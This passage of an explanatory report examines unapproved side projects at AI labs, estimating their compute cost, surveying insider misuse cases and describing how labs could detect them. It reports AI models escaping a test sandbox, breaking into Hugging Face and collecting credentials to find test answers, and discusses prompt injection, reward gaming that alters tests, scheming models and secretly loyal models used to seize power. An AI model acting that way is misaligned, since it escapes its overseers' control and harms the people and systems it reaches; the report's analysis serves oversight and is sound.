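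Claude Code makes a stronger case than Meena for delaying judgement, because its early version was unimpressive. Cherny says that in September 2024 it could not really code yet. In February 2025 it still wrote perhaps 10% of his code. A committee reviewing it in the first week would have seen a chat window that could name a song. Waiting gave colleagues time to show that they wanted the tool and Anthropic time to train models that used it better. Anthropic also held back most of its investment until there were signs of demand, and the original team was only three people.

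The team still works this way. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, noted in July 2026 that the team gives new Claude Code features to Anthropic's staff first and releases only those they keep using. This is an easy and fairly reliable test of usefulness, since engineers won't stick with a bad tool for long, but it is a poor test of safety. Claude Code can read files and run commands on its user's computer, and engineers may be very fond of a tool that has more access than it should. *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude Code and its sister product Cowork remained open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the AI in a web page. Anthropic also added protection against deletion after a user accidentally removed files.

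Anthropic's launch reviewers probably had an easier job than Google's, because Claude Code was a new way to use a model that Anthropic already sold, while Meena was a new model. If Cherny had quietly retrained Sonnet to make the tool work better, many engineers would have been using an unreviewed model before the launch review.

The tool's origin was only partly accidental. Cherny called it accidental, but he said in the same answer that Anthropic had long bet on coding. 凤凰网科技's *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？* (2026), a Chinese report based on Anthropic's history of the product, traces the company's work on coding models back to 2021. Anthropic's researchers had connected a model to a command line so that it could run its own code, and in 2022 the company built a coding assistant as an add-on to a text editor. This fits Augsdörfer's view that people's side projects stay close to what their company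 already knows. The surprise for people at Anthropic was that engineers wanted the tool in a terminal.

### The projects nobody hears about

These two stories, like that of Toshiba's laptop, cannot show how often side projects succeed. Using them that way would be survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be seen. Journalists ask where a popular product came from, but hardly anyone interviews an engineer about a tool that a few colleagues tried and then forgot.

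A little arithmetic shows how badly this can mislead. Let s be the true share of side projects that succeed, a the chance that outsiders hear about a success, and b the chance that they hear about a failure. The share of successes among the stories outsiders hear is then:

s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that outsiders hear about half of the successes but only one failure in 200. Out of 1,000 side projects, they would hear of the following:

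| True success rate | Successes heard of | Failures heard of | Successes as a share of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 4.9 | 67% |
| 10% | 50 | 4.5 | 92% |
| 50% | 250 | 2.5 | 99% |

The true success rate rises 25-fold from the first row to the last, yet most stories are about successes in every row. Even if only 2% of projects succeeded, two stories picked at random would both be about successes roughly 45% of the time. Nobody knows the real values of a and b at AI companies, so nobody can calculate the success rate from the stories.

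Well-documented AI side projects that simply failed are hard to find, as one would expect from survivorship bias. Meena comes closest to a project that management stopped, but management stopped only its release, and the technology ended up in a product. Its story also came out in unusual circumstances, after two prominent researchers had quit over it and ChatGPT had made Google's caution newsworthy.

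Before Claude Code, Anthropic had an internal research tool called Clide, which Cherny recalls was heavy and took about a minute to start. Clide may well have been official work, and it is now mentioned mostly as Claude Code's predecessor. Anthropic's announcement about Labs names five successes, including Claude Code and Cowork, and no abandoned projects. Yet Cherny told Platformer that many of the team's ideas were weird and that nobody knew whether they would work. The announcement was also a recruitment notice, so it is unsurprising that it lists no failures.

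To calculate a success rate, a lab would have to record projects when they start and follow all of them, including the dull ones. Masoudnia's count of bootleg projects includes failures, so it comes closer to this than anything from an AI company, but it relies on the bootleggers' own accounts.

Openness also affects which side projects become known. De Freitas recruited helpers across Google, and Cherny posted his demo on Slack. Someone who secretly retrains an internal model has reason to keep quiet even if the result is good, and more reason if it is dangerous. De Freitas's and Cherny's projects are therefore better evidence for giving staff time and freedom to explore than for tolerating hidden projects.

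## What could one employee build with a small share of a lab's compute?

One employee could probably use less than 1% of a lab's chips to turn its best internal model into a new version that behaves quite differently, or to run hundreds of agents for a day. In Project B, an invented case, a researcher retrains an internal model to debug code. The retraining takes a tiny fraction of the compute the lab used to train the original model, but the new model keeps nearly all of the original's abilities.

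### The size of Project B

Researchers measure training compute in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. The total is:

C = N × P × U × T

N is the number of chips and P is each chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chip reaches, and T is the running time in seconds.

Suppose the researcher uses 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips for ten days, or 864,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for chips of this kind. That gives:

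256 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 864,000 ≈ 8.75 × 10²² operations

The project uses a little under a thousandth of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several AI laws. At a lab with 100,000 chips, it takes up about 0.26% of them for ten days.

The largest labs have far more chips than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI had about 100,000 at the end of 2023. Roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to serving customers, so Project B would have needed about 0.03% of what was left for research and training.

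A utilisation of 40% is also generous. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for most training, and less for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Chips work less efficiently there because the model has to write out all its attempts. At 10% utilisation, the same chips would perform only 2.2 × 10²² operations in the same ten days. A lab that ranked projects by operations would rank this one lower, although it used just as much hardware. Counting GPU-hours avoids this problem because Project B uses 61,440 of them at either utilisation.

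The project would be easier to spot on a smaller cluster. For example, it would take up 1.6% of the larger Meta research cluster and use as many GPU-hours as about 1,500 average jobs there. The researcher would also have to split the run into at least two jobs because of Meta's seven-day limit on jobs.

The purpose of the run wouldn't look odd either, because most of a lab's research compute goes to work that never becomes a product. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6% over slightly different periods. The rest paid for work such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

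The OpenAI figure is rough because Epoch AI combined reports of the company's total compute spending with its own estimates of the released models' training costs. The total was about $5 billion, which leaves around $4.5 billion for everything except final training runs. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume, Project B would cost between $92,000 and $184,000, or at most about 0.004% of the $4.5 billion.

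### What a derived model inherits

The formula counts only the compute that the researcher adds. If the lab used 10²⁶ operations to train the original model, the derived model's total training compute is 1.000875 × 10²⁶ operations. Nearly all of the new model's ability was already in the weights when the researcher copied them.

With Project B's compute, the researcher could build a variant of one of the most capable models in the world, but could train only a much less impressive budget model from scratch. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model whose entire training took about 250,000 GPU-hours, mostly on Nvidia's older A100 chips, and cost about €500,000. An H100's peak speed is roughly three times an A100's, so Project B's compute would cover about three-quarters of that training.

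A project at the information company Thomson Reuters shows how much extra training can improve an existing model (Chen, Parker and colleagues, *Thomson*, 2026). The team started with Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The final training run took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in GPU time, and the team never had more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The model's average score across the team's benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Its score on a benchmark of legal tasks for agents rose from 70.6 to 85.7.

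The benchmarks lean heavily towards law, tax and journalism, the fields the team cared about, and the model's coding score fell. The effort cost about $40 million and employed up to three dozen engineers and scientists. Those figures probably overstate what one lab employee would need, because most of the money went on experiments and on research and infrastructure that the team can reuse. An employee can often get the equivalent from colleagues, along with a much better model to start from.

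Other published figures for post-training vary widely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn an ordinary language model into one that reasons through problems. This cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training an open model on example answers using 256 GPUs for 36 hours at a time, or about 9,200 GPU-hours per run. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records a reinforcement learning run of 763 GPU-hours, while *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts reinforcement learning at about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the compute for one full set of models.

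| Training | GPU-hours | Compared with Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 763 | 1% |
| All post-training in *EngGPT2* | 4,000 | 7% |
| One run on example answers in *Olmo 3* | 9,200 | 15% |
| The R1 run in *DeepSeek-R1* | 41,000 | 67% |
| Project B | 61,440 | 100% |
| Thomson's final run, from Chen and colleagues | 87,842 | 143% |
| Reinforcement learning in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* | 1,400,000 | 23 times as much |

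The comparison is loose because the chips differ. Most of the smaller figures also leave out failed attempts. The Olmo team ran each stage several times to find good settings, including four parallel runs on example answers. A researcher working alone would probably need several attempts too.

None of these figures comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose post-training may well be bigger than anything in the table. One employee could not repeat all of that post-training unnoticed, but would not need to, because the internal model is already post-trained.

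### Projects that train nothing

Project C, the group of agents that does AI research at night, shows that an employee can do a lot without making a new model. How much the employee can do depends on how many agents they can run and what those agents have permission to access or change.

The best public example of the possible scale is an official project. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a biology group that the company formed in the spring of 2026 to see whether AI models could speed up discoveries. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) explains how the search worked. The scientists wrote one research brief, asking for new kinds of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and gave the agents a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents ran on a model called Claude Mythos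 5. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went.

The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and took 949 agent sessions. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read. The main discovery came from a side investigation, when an agent noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA next to an unusual enzyme.

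The run probably needed little compute. It processed 215.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and a common rule of thumb is two operations per token for each parameter the model uses. If Mythos 5 uses a trillion parameters per token, which is only a guess, the total is about 4.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.5% of Project B's compute. Even if that estimate is ten times too low, the run would have used only about 5% of Project B's compute, and none of it would count as training compute.

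Agents can also use many chips indirectly, by running other software. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic let two models run specialist design programs for 48 hours with up to 12,500 H100-hours of compute. Using the full amount would take an average of about 260 chips at once, about as many as in Project B.

Both projects had teams expecting results. The agents in an unsanctioned run would report only to the person who started it, who might not be monitoring them. That person could write instructions to look for security flaws in the lab's own software as quickly as instructions to study enzymes.

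### What could go wrong

The most obvious danger is a capability that nobody has tested. Labs test new models for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers, but they can't test a model they don't know about, and the person who made it may not know what to test for. Chen and colleagues expected their training only to preserve Thomson's performance outside its main fields, but that performance improved. Their surprise was a welcome one, but a model that gets better at long debugging tasks might also get better at finding security flaws, since both involve working out how a program can fail.

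Extra training can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when its makers are trying to improve its behaviour. Chen and colleagues report this effect in Snowdon, a version of the same Qwen model that they retrained to follow different values. Its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3, but its scores fell from 95.9 to 78.8 in adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and from 66.7 to 42.2 for robustness. The finished Thomson scored higher than Snowdon on adversarial testing and robustness, but still lower than the original Qwen.

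Retraining of this kind can take very little compute. The stage that changed the model's values took 210 of Thomson's 87,842 GPU-hours, which would be about 50 minutes on Project B's chips. The Thomson team's safety benchmarks revealed the drop, but the researcher in Project B has checked only whether the new model can debug.

A flawed reward can cause subtler damage. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a model rewarded for answers that seemed helpful learned to score well while getting worse at complex reasoning. A debugging model rewarded when tests pass might likewise learn to alter the tests.

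Copies of a model are easy to lose track of. A ten-day run normally saves checkpoints, and a colleague might build on one without knowing how the researcher made it. Kwon and Casper point out that labs can keep retraining internal systems and splitting them into new versions without the pauses for checking that a public release provides. If the lab later withdraws the original model because of a fault, the copies may stay in use.

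In July 2026, OpenAI had to withdraw a model quickly after an accident during a test it was running. Gil (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Rogue AI Agent Didn't Just Hack Hugging Face*, reports that the company was measuring how well several models, including an internal prototype, could exploit software flaws. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got online through a flaw in a server OpenAI used to download software. They then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted access to it, which it could not have done with a copy it didn't know existed.

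The same accident shows why it matters which credentials (passwords and access keys) an agent can use. The models found exposed logins for four accounts on other companies' services and used one account as a staging point for the attack. Inside Hugging Face they collected more credentials, which let them move between internal clusters over a weekend. The agents in Project C could get that far inside their own lab without stealing anything, because they run with their owner's permissions. They can read what the owner can read and submit jobs in the owner's name. The cluster's records would not show whether the owner or an agent had decided to start a job. Kwon and Casper warn that a badly written prompt could be enough to make an internal system pursue a harmful goal, so the owner would not have to intend any harm.

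Project C has a further problem because its agents work on AI itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a lab could unknowingly automate AI research with a scheming model, meaning one that secretly pursues goals its developers do not share. Such a model could gain access to more resources as the lab gave it more of the work. If Project C's agents were scheming, a training method they recommended could influence later models, and the people who adopted it might not know that agents had devised it.

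The most far-reaching concern is that a few insiders could use powerful AI for their own ends. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in a country. People who attempt this have always needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and they can be stopped if enough of those people refuse. AI systems that could do the same work would remove the need for their cooperation.

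"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. People inside an AI project could train a model to be secretly loyal, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves them when it matters. Or a few people could keep to themselves a system far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks or designing weapons. The last two could begin as unsanctioned projects. A secretly loyal model could be a derived model whose real purpose only its makers know, and a few people could keep a system to themselves by running many agents without telling anyone what the agents are for.

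Stix and colleagues also worry about power building up without outsiders noticing, but their concern is a whole company whose AI speeds up its own research. An ordinary employee would find either route hard, because a secretly loyal model would have to pass the lab's tests and come into wide use, and one person's quota would probably run out long before it could support a large number of AI agents. A chief executive would face fewer obstacles and could approve the project, which would then no longer be unsanctioned. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues worry mostly about leaders. Their argument is a forecast about AI that can replace large numbers of people, and there are no past cases to test it against. If they are right, requiring approval would do little to stop a leader who can approve their own project.

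### Are side projects the right thing to worry about?

Most side projects are harmless, and many of those at AI labs are probably scripts like Project A. Treating every one as a threat would waste reviewers' time and annoy engineers. But a lab can't identify the dangerous ones by size alone, because the 210 GPU-hours that changed the Qwen model's values are only about as much as five average jobs use on Meta's clusters. It would do better to look at what each project does. Project B changes a model's weights and Project C starts jobs on its own, so a lab could look closely at both. It could leave Project A alone, since that project does neither.

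The argument that approved research is more dangerous overall is harder to answer. Official projects use nearly all of a lab's compute, produce most of its new capabilities, and have accidents too. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an official test. Anthropic got a setting wrong and gave about 50,000 people access to models without biological weapons filters. If a lab could supervise only its official research or only its side projects, it should choose the official research.

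An accident like the attack on Hugging Face would be harder to deal with if it began in a side project. According to Gil, that attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, and OpenAI took responsibility several days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI had official tests and a known set of models to check. If the attack had come from one employee's unregistered copy, investigators would first have had to discover it, and the only person who could tell them about it would have had good reason not to.

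## How have insiders misused company compute and models?

In three of the documented cases, staff at publicly funded research centres mined cryptocurrency on their employers' computers. Three more cases come from AI companies. An intern at ByteDance interfered with colleagues' training runs, xAI blamed employees for unapproved changes to its chatbot Grok, and a Microsoft team published a model without running a test that the company required.

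Sorting these cases by what the person did is more useful than sorting them by motive, which is often disputed or unknown. Theft of resources is using an organisation's computers for private gain. Sabotage is deliberately damaging other people's work. An unauthorised change alters a system that others rely on, without the required approval. A skipped review occurs when a team does work it is allowed to do but leaves out a required check.

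### Mining cryptocurrency on research computers

Cryptocurrency mining means running a very large number of calculations in the hope of earning new digital coins. It uses a lot of hardware and electricity, and when someone mines on an employer's machines, the employer pays for both while the miner keeps the coins.

A researcher mined bitcoin on two university supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF's Office of Inspector General reported in March 2014 that he had used more than $150,000 worth of computer time to produce bitcoins then worth $8,000 to $10,000. He said he was running tests, but neither university had authorised any, and both thought he might have tried to hide what he was doing. He lost access to every supercomputer the NSF funded, and the agency suspended him from all federal funding.

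Six months later, NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014) found too little evidence to establish criminal intent. It recommended a three-year ban and recovery of the costs, but he eventually agreed to an 18-month exclusion and 100 hours of community service. According to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018), an auction of the bitcoins then returned almost $820,000 to the NSF. This was more than five times the cost of the computer time because bitcoin's price had risen.

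Russia punished its cryptocurrency miners much more harshly. Three employees of the nuclear research centre in Sarov mined bitcoin from May to September 2017. According to court materials cited in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019), they worked mostly at night on unused computers and caused $17,700 in damage. One man was sentenced to three years and three months in a penal colony for offences that included spreading a computer virus. Another received a four-year suspended sentence, and the third was fined $7,000.

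Press reports disagree about which machines they used. The Moscow Times describes a supercomputer, while Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019) refers to idle work computers on the institute's local network. Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018) says the centre caught the group after they connected a supercomputer, normally kept offline for security, to the internet. If so, an outsider who got in through that connection could have done much more harm than the $17,700 figure suggests.

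The Australian case involved a contractor whom CSIRO, the national science agency, hired in January 2018 to archive data and support software. His job gave him access to the agency's servers and supercomputers. Information Age's *CSIRO cryptocurrency miner pleads guilty* reports that he used them to mine the cryptocurrencies Ethereum and Monero. CSIRO noticed that its systems were seriously impaired and called the police, who searched his home that March. The Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020) puts his earnings at about A$9,400 and the cost to CSIRO at A$76,000 or more. The mining took capacity away from medical research, climate modelling and the study of pulsars.

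CSIRO found the problem within about three months, but the legal case took much longer. Police charged the contractor in May 2019, according to iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer*. He pleaded guilty in February 2020, and in September a court sentenced him to 15 months, to be served in the community, with 300 hours of community service.

Mining bitcoin this way made financial sense only for someone who wasn't paying for the computers. The American researcher used about $15 to $19 of computer time for every dollar of bitcoin, at the prices of the day. At CSIRO the ratio was about eight to one.

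These sums would be tiny at a large AI lab. The $150,000 of computer time in the NSF case, which led to a federal investigation at two universities, is in the same range as the cost of Project B. A lab could easily miss a loss of that size in its accounts.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of AI models that summer. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports that, according to the company, the interference affected no commercial project. The company also said that online rumours of 8,000 affected GPUs and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated.

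ByteDance later claimed that the intern had tampered with the code of a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance dismissed him in August and sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that it is unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, especially for so much. Soon afterwards, a paper with the intern as first author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

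The intern gave his side in October 2026, when he was running a start-up that investors valued at $200 million. ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that he admitted on a podcast to interfering with a colleague's jobs but denied that he wanted the compute. He called it a matter of simple justice. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises his explanation that another intern had priority on the GPUs and had stopped teammates' jobs, and that complaints to managers had achieved nothing. He said he had stopped the other intern's jobs about five times over ten days.

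The same day, former colleagues published a technical report with a very different account. They say the interference began in March 2024 and ended only on 30 July, when someone caught him in the act. They say it affected two projects: LlamaGen, an image generator that used fewer than 100 GPUs, and Goku, a video generator important to the company's strategy. They add that engineers who maintained the computing systems also lost time. ifeng checked the backgrounds of three named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on Goku's research paper. Those two were in a position to know what happened, though this doesn't prove every allegation.

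Z Finance finds the intern's explanation hard to believe because the first project affected was small and nobody was monopolising the GPUs, and because the alleged tampering wasted GPU time instead of freeing it for others. Both objections depend on the colleagues' report, which the intern had not publicly answered when Z Finance published its article. The lawsuit hasn't settled the matter either. ByteDance's appeal, which suggests that the first court did not give it everything it wanted, is still pending.

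ByteDance and the intern agree that the dispute was about how the team shared its GPUs. A shortage of GPUs seems to have led someone to attack a colleague's project, whereas in Mainemelis's theory structural strain leads people to start hidden projects. This is a single disputed case, but it is a reason for labs to take complaints about GPU allocation seriously.

If the colleagues' dates are right, experiments began going wrong in March and the company took more than four months to find the cause. Training runs fail for many ordinary reasons, so people may be slow to suspect sabotage, and the colleagues allege that he made the trouble look like hardware faults.

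### The changes to Grok

Early on 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. Newsday (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an employee had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, against company policy. The employee had edited Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that the change happened at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and skipped the normal code review.

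Users noticed almost at once, and Grok seemed normal again the next day. xAI published its explanation within about 48 hours, according to WSVN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions*. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI was also adding safeguards to stop employees from changing Grok without a review. xAI did not name the employee, explain the motive or disclose any punishment.

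Outsiders have only the company's word for most of this, and a company has an obvious interest in blaming one unnamed person. Grok said its prompt had told it to accept the genocide story as real, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that chatbots often make things up.

It was also the second such incident in three months. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change in February. If both explanations are true, whatever xAI did after February did not stop an employee from bypassing the review in May.

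The employee needed no training run and almost no compute, yet the edit changed the chatbot's answers across a social network. People found the problem quickly because the chatbot was public. Far fewer people would see the effects of a similar edit to an internal coding agent, and they might attribute its odd behaviour to the model.

### A missed test at Microsoft

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, a language model that anyone could download, and deleted it within hours. The team said in an apology, quoted by Android Authority (2024), that it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new release process, and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks for offensive or harmful output.

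Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every AI model before publication, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft takes down AI model published by Beijing-based researchers*. Microsoft has described a joint board of this kind with OpenAI, with procedures dating from 2021 and detailed documents for each review. The researchers could evidently still put a model online without the required approval.

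Microsoft deleted a language model that it had released without a safety test, but several people had already downloaded it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, and copies soon spread. The test might have found nothing wrong, but if it had found a problem, Microsoft could no longer have withdrawn the model.

This is misuse only in the broadest sense. The team broke a company rule, but it says it did so by accident, and it published the model under its own name rather than trying to hide it. The case is useful because a well-meant side project could easily go wrong in the same way.

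### Stealing information

Some of the best-known insider cases of 2026 involve information rather than compute. In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company found the device on 30 September, a few days after the engineer allegedly planted it. OpenAI reported the discovery to the FBI, which arrested the engineer on 9 October. The company also dismissed the engineer.

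The charge alleges that the engineer eavesdropped on conversations. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint also alleges that the engineer was near the room about six times in September without authority to use it. It does not give a purpose for the recordings.

Two court rulings in 2026 also dealt with stolen information. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal trade secrets. In the other case, a judge upheld a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets but acquitted him of espionage. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble"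 and found that it did not prove the engineer had intentionally worked with the Chinese government.

A hidden recorder is hard to explain innocently, but an unexplained training job usually has an innocent reason, so a lab that treated every such job as a likely theft would mostly be wrong.

### Which cases look like side projects?

| Case | Kind of misuse | Access used | Motive | How it came to light | Time until discovery |
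|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Theft of resources | A researcher's access to two supercomputers | Apparently money; he claimed to be running tests | Reports to the inspector general | Not published |
| Sarov | Theft of resources | Employees' access to the centre's computers | Apparently money | Reportedly an internet connection | About four months |
| CSIRO | Theft of resources | Access that came with a contractor's job | Money | Impaired systems | Up to about three months |
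| ByteDance | Sabotage | An intern's access to the team's code and shared files | Disputed | Colleagues say someone caught him in the act | More than four months, if the colleagues are right |
| Grok | Unauthorised change | Ability to edit the system prompt | Unknown | Users saw the chatbot's replies | Hours |
| WizardLM-2 | Skipped review | A team's access to its own model | None; the team says it forgot | Microsoft realised after publication | Hours |

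The mining cases most resemble side projects in the access they used. The Sarov group worked mostly at night on idle machines, much as the agents in Project C do. A scheduler runs mining programs and experiments alike as jobs. They differ in the purpose of the calculation and who benefits from it, but the scheduler's basic record shows neither. The American researcher's claim to be running tests was plausible enough that investigators could not establish criminal intent.

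Sabotage is easier to tell apart from an unsanctioned project, because it requires interfering with other people's work. The researcher in Project B could retrain a model without touching a colleague's files. Project C is less clear-cut, because its agents could overwrite shared data by mistake, and a colleague who lost a week of training could not tell at first whether it was deliberate.

An unauthorised change can closely resemble the bootleg improvements that Augsdörfer saw researchers slip into existing projects. An engineer who quietly edits a prompt to stop a chatbot giving bad medical advice would need the same access as the xAI employee who changed Grok, and might skip the same review. That employee's motive is unknown, and they may have believed the edit was an improvement.

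WizardLM-2 is the best match for Project B because in both cases capable people with proper access made something useful but left out a check. Microsoft found its mistake within hours because the model was public. Project B's model would stay in the lab's storage, where colleagues might use it for months before anyone asked how it had been tested.

Employees can tell little from past penalties about what to expect. The mining case with the smallest financial loss led to the longest prison sentence, though it took place at a nuclear weapons centre and involved a virus. The American researcher used far more computer time and was not prosecuted.

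### How often does this happen?

Public cases are not enough to answer this question, because which cases become public depends heavily on who has to disclose what. The NSF's inspector general reports to Congress, and the Russian and Australian cases went through criminal courts, but a private lab can usually dismiss someone without announcing it. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but confirmed the incident only in October, after an account of it had spread on the messaging app WeChat.

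If companies detect half of all misuse and one in ten detected cases becomes public, each public case represents 20 actual cases. If they detect a tenth and one in a hundred of those becomes public, each represents 1,000. Nobody outside the companies knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the companies know only about the cases they have detected.

The cases that never became public probably also differ from the ones that did. Sabotage has victims who want an explanation, and a strange chatbot or a deleted model attracts attention. None of these six cases involved an employee secretly training a model for internal use. Such projects may be rare, but they could also be fairly common and go unreported, because they don't anger colleagues or puzzle the public.

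## How can a lab find projects it never approved?

A lab can find many unapproved projects by comparing records it mostly already has with a register of every project allowed to use company compute. It requires every job to have an owner and a registered purpose, and checks the jobs against the register. It then tracks where each derived model came from and where its copies are, logs the use of internal models, and asks owners about anything still unexplained.

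AI companies have published little about doing this to find their own employees' projects. The technical parts come mostly from supercomputing centres. The best-documented monitoring at a lab, OpenAI's, looks for misbehaving AI agents, not unapproved work by people. The results would be uneven, as the three invented projects show.

| Step | Project A (script) | Project B (retrained model) | Project C (agents at night) |
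|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and purpose for every job | Nothing, since it submits no jobs | An owner, and another project's purpose | An owner, and a purpose that may not fit |
| Comparison with the register | Nothing | Training under an evaluation project | Agents starting jobs, if the register covers that |
| Record of derived models | Nothing | A new model with no entry | Leftover test models |
| Log of model use | Regular automated requests | Colleagues using an unknown model | Heavy use overnight |
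| Review with the owner | A harmless tool | Missing safety tests | Missing permission for the agents |

### An owner and a purpose for every job

Slurm, the scheduling program on Meta's research clusters, can keep a permanent record of each job, including its name, the user who submitted it, its start and end times, the chips assigned to it, and the account to charge, which is a team's or project's budget. A lab can use these records to work out how many GPU-hours each person and team used in a week, much as supercomputing centres do when they charge research groups for their time.

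None of the fields reliably shows what a job is for. The user chooses the job's name, which is often something like "test2". Slurm has an optional label called a workload characterisation key, and administrators can set the scheduler to refuse jobs with a label that the user has no permission to use. A lab could use this label to hold a project number from its register. Researchers would put the number in the script they already reuse, so they would not have to fill in a form for each job, which they would not tolerate on a cluster that receives 7,200 jobs a day.

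The requirement alone uncovers very few unapproved projects. Project A sends requests to a model that is already running, so it submits no job. Project B has an owner and a valid project number because the researcher is working under an approved evaluation project. Project C's jobs carry its owner's name and use the team's quota.

But choosing a number makes people think about permission. The owner of Project C would look through the team's registered projects and find none that mentions agents starting jobs. Someone who had never thought to ask for permission might ask then, particularly if registering a project takes only a few minutes.

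The purpose also has to be specific. "Research" would fit every job in the lab. "Measure the coding ability of this model, without training it" is much more useful, because the lab can check it against a record of what the job did.

### Comparing jobs with the register

Accountants call this kind of comparison reconciliation. They match two separately kept lists and investigate any entries that don't match. For each job, a simple database query can check whether the owner belongs to the project and whether the project is still open and within its compute budget. It is harder to check whether the job did the kind of work given in the project's description.

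Project B would probably fail the budget check. Suppose the register allows the evaluation project 5,000 GPU-hours a week. The researcher's 256 chips use 43,008 in a full week, nearly nine times as much. But the stage of Thomson Reuters' training that changed a model's values took 210 GPU-hours, well within the same budget. A lab that checked only the amount of compute would miss retraining on that scale.

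Training a model places different demands on hardware than running one. Standard training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips hold the weights, the corrections to them and running averages of past corrections. Running the model takes about two bytes per parameter, plus working memory for the text. Training on many chips also repeats the same cycle of calculation and communication thousands of times and periodically writes large checkpoints to storage. A lab can see much of this in routine measurements of memory, power and network traffic without reading anyone's code.

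In 2018, researchers at Boston University and Sandia National Laboratories used measurements of this kind to build Taxonomist, a system that identifies programs on a supercomputer by their hardware use. Program names are unreliable because users compile and name their own software. Taxonomist learned the patterns of known applications and marked anything unfamiliar as unknown. The researchers tried it on standard test programs, cryptocurrency miners and six months of applications from a working supercomputer, and it classified nearly all of them correctly. Such a system might have caught the miners at CSIRO or Sarov much sooner.

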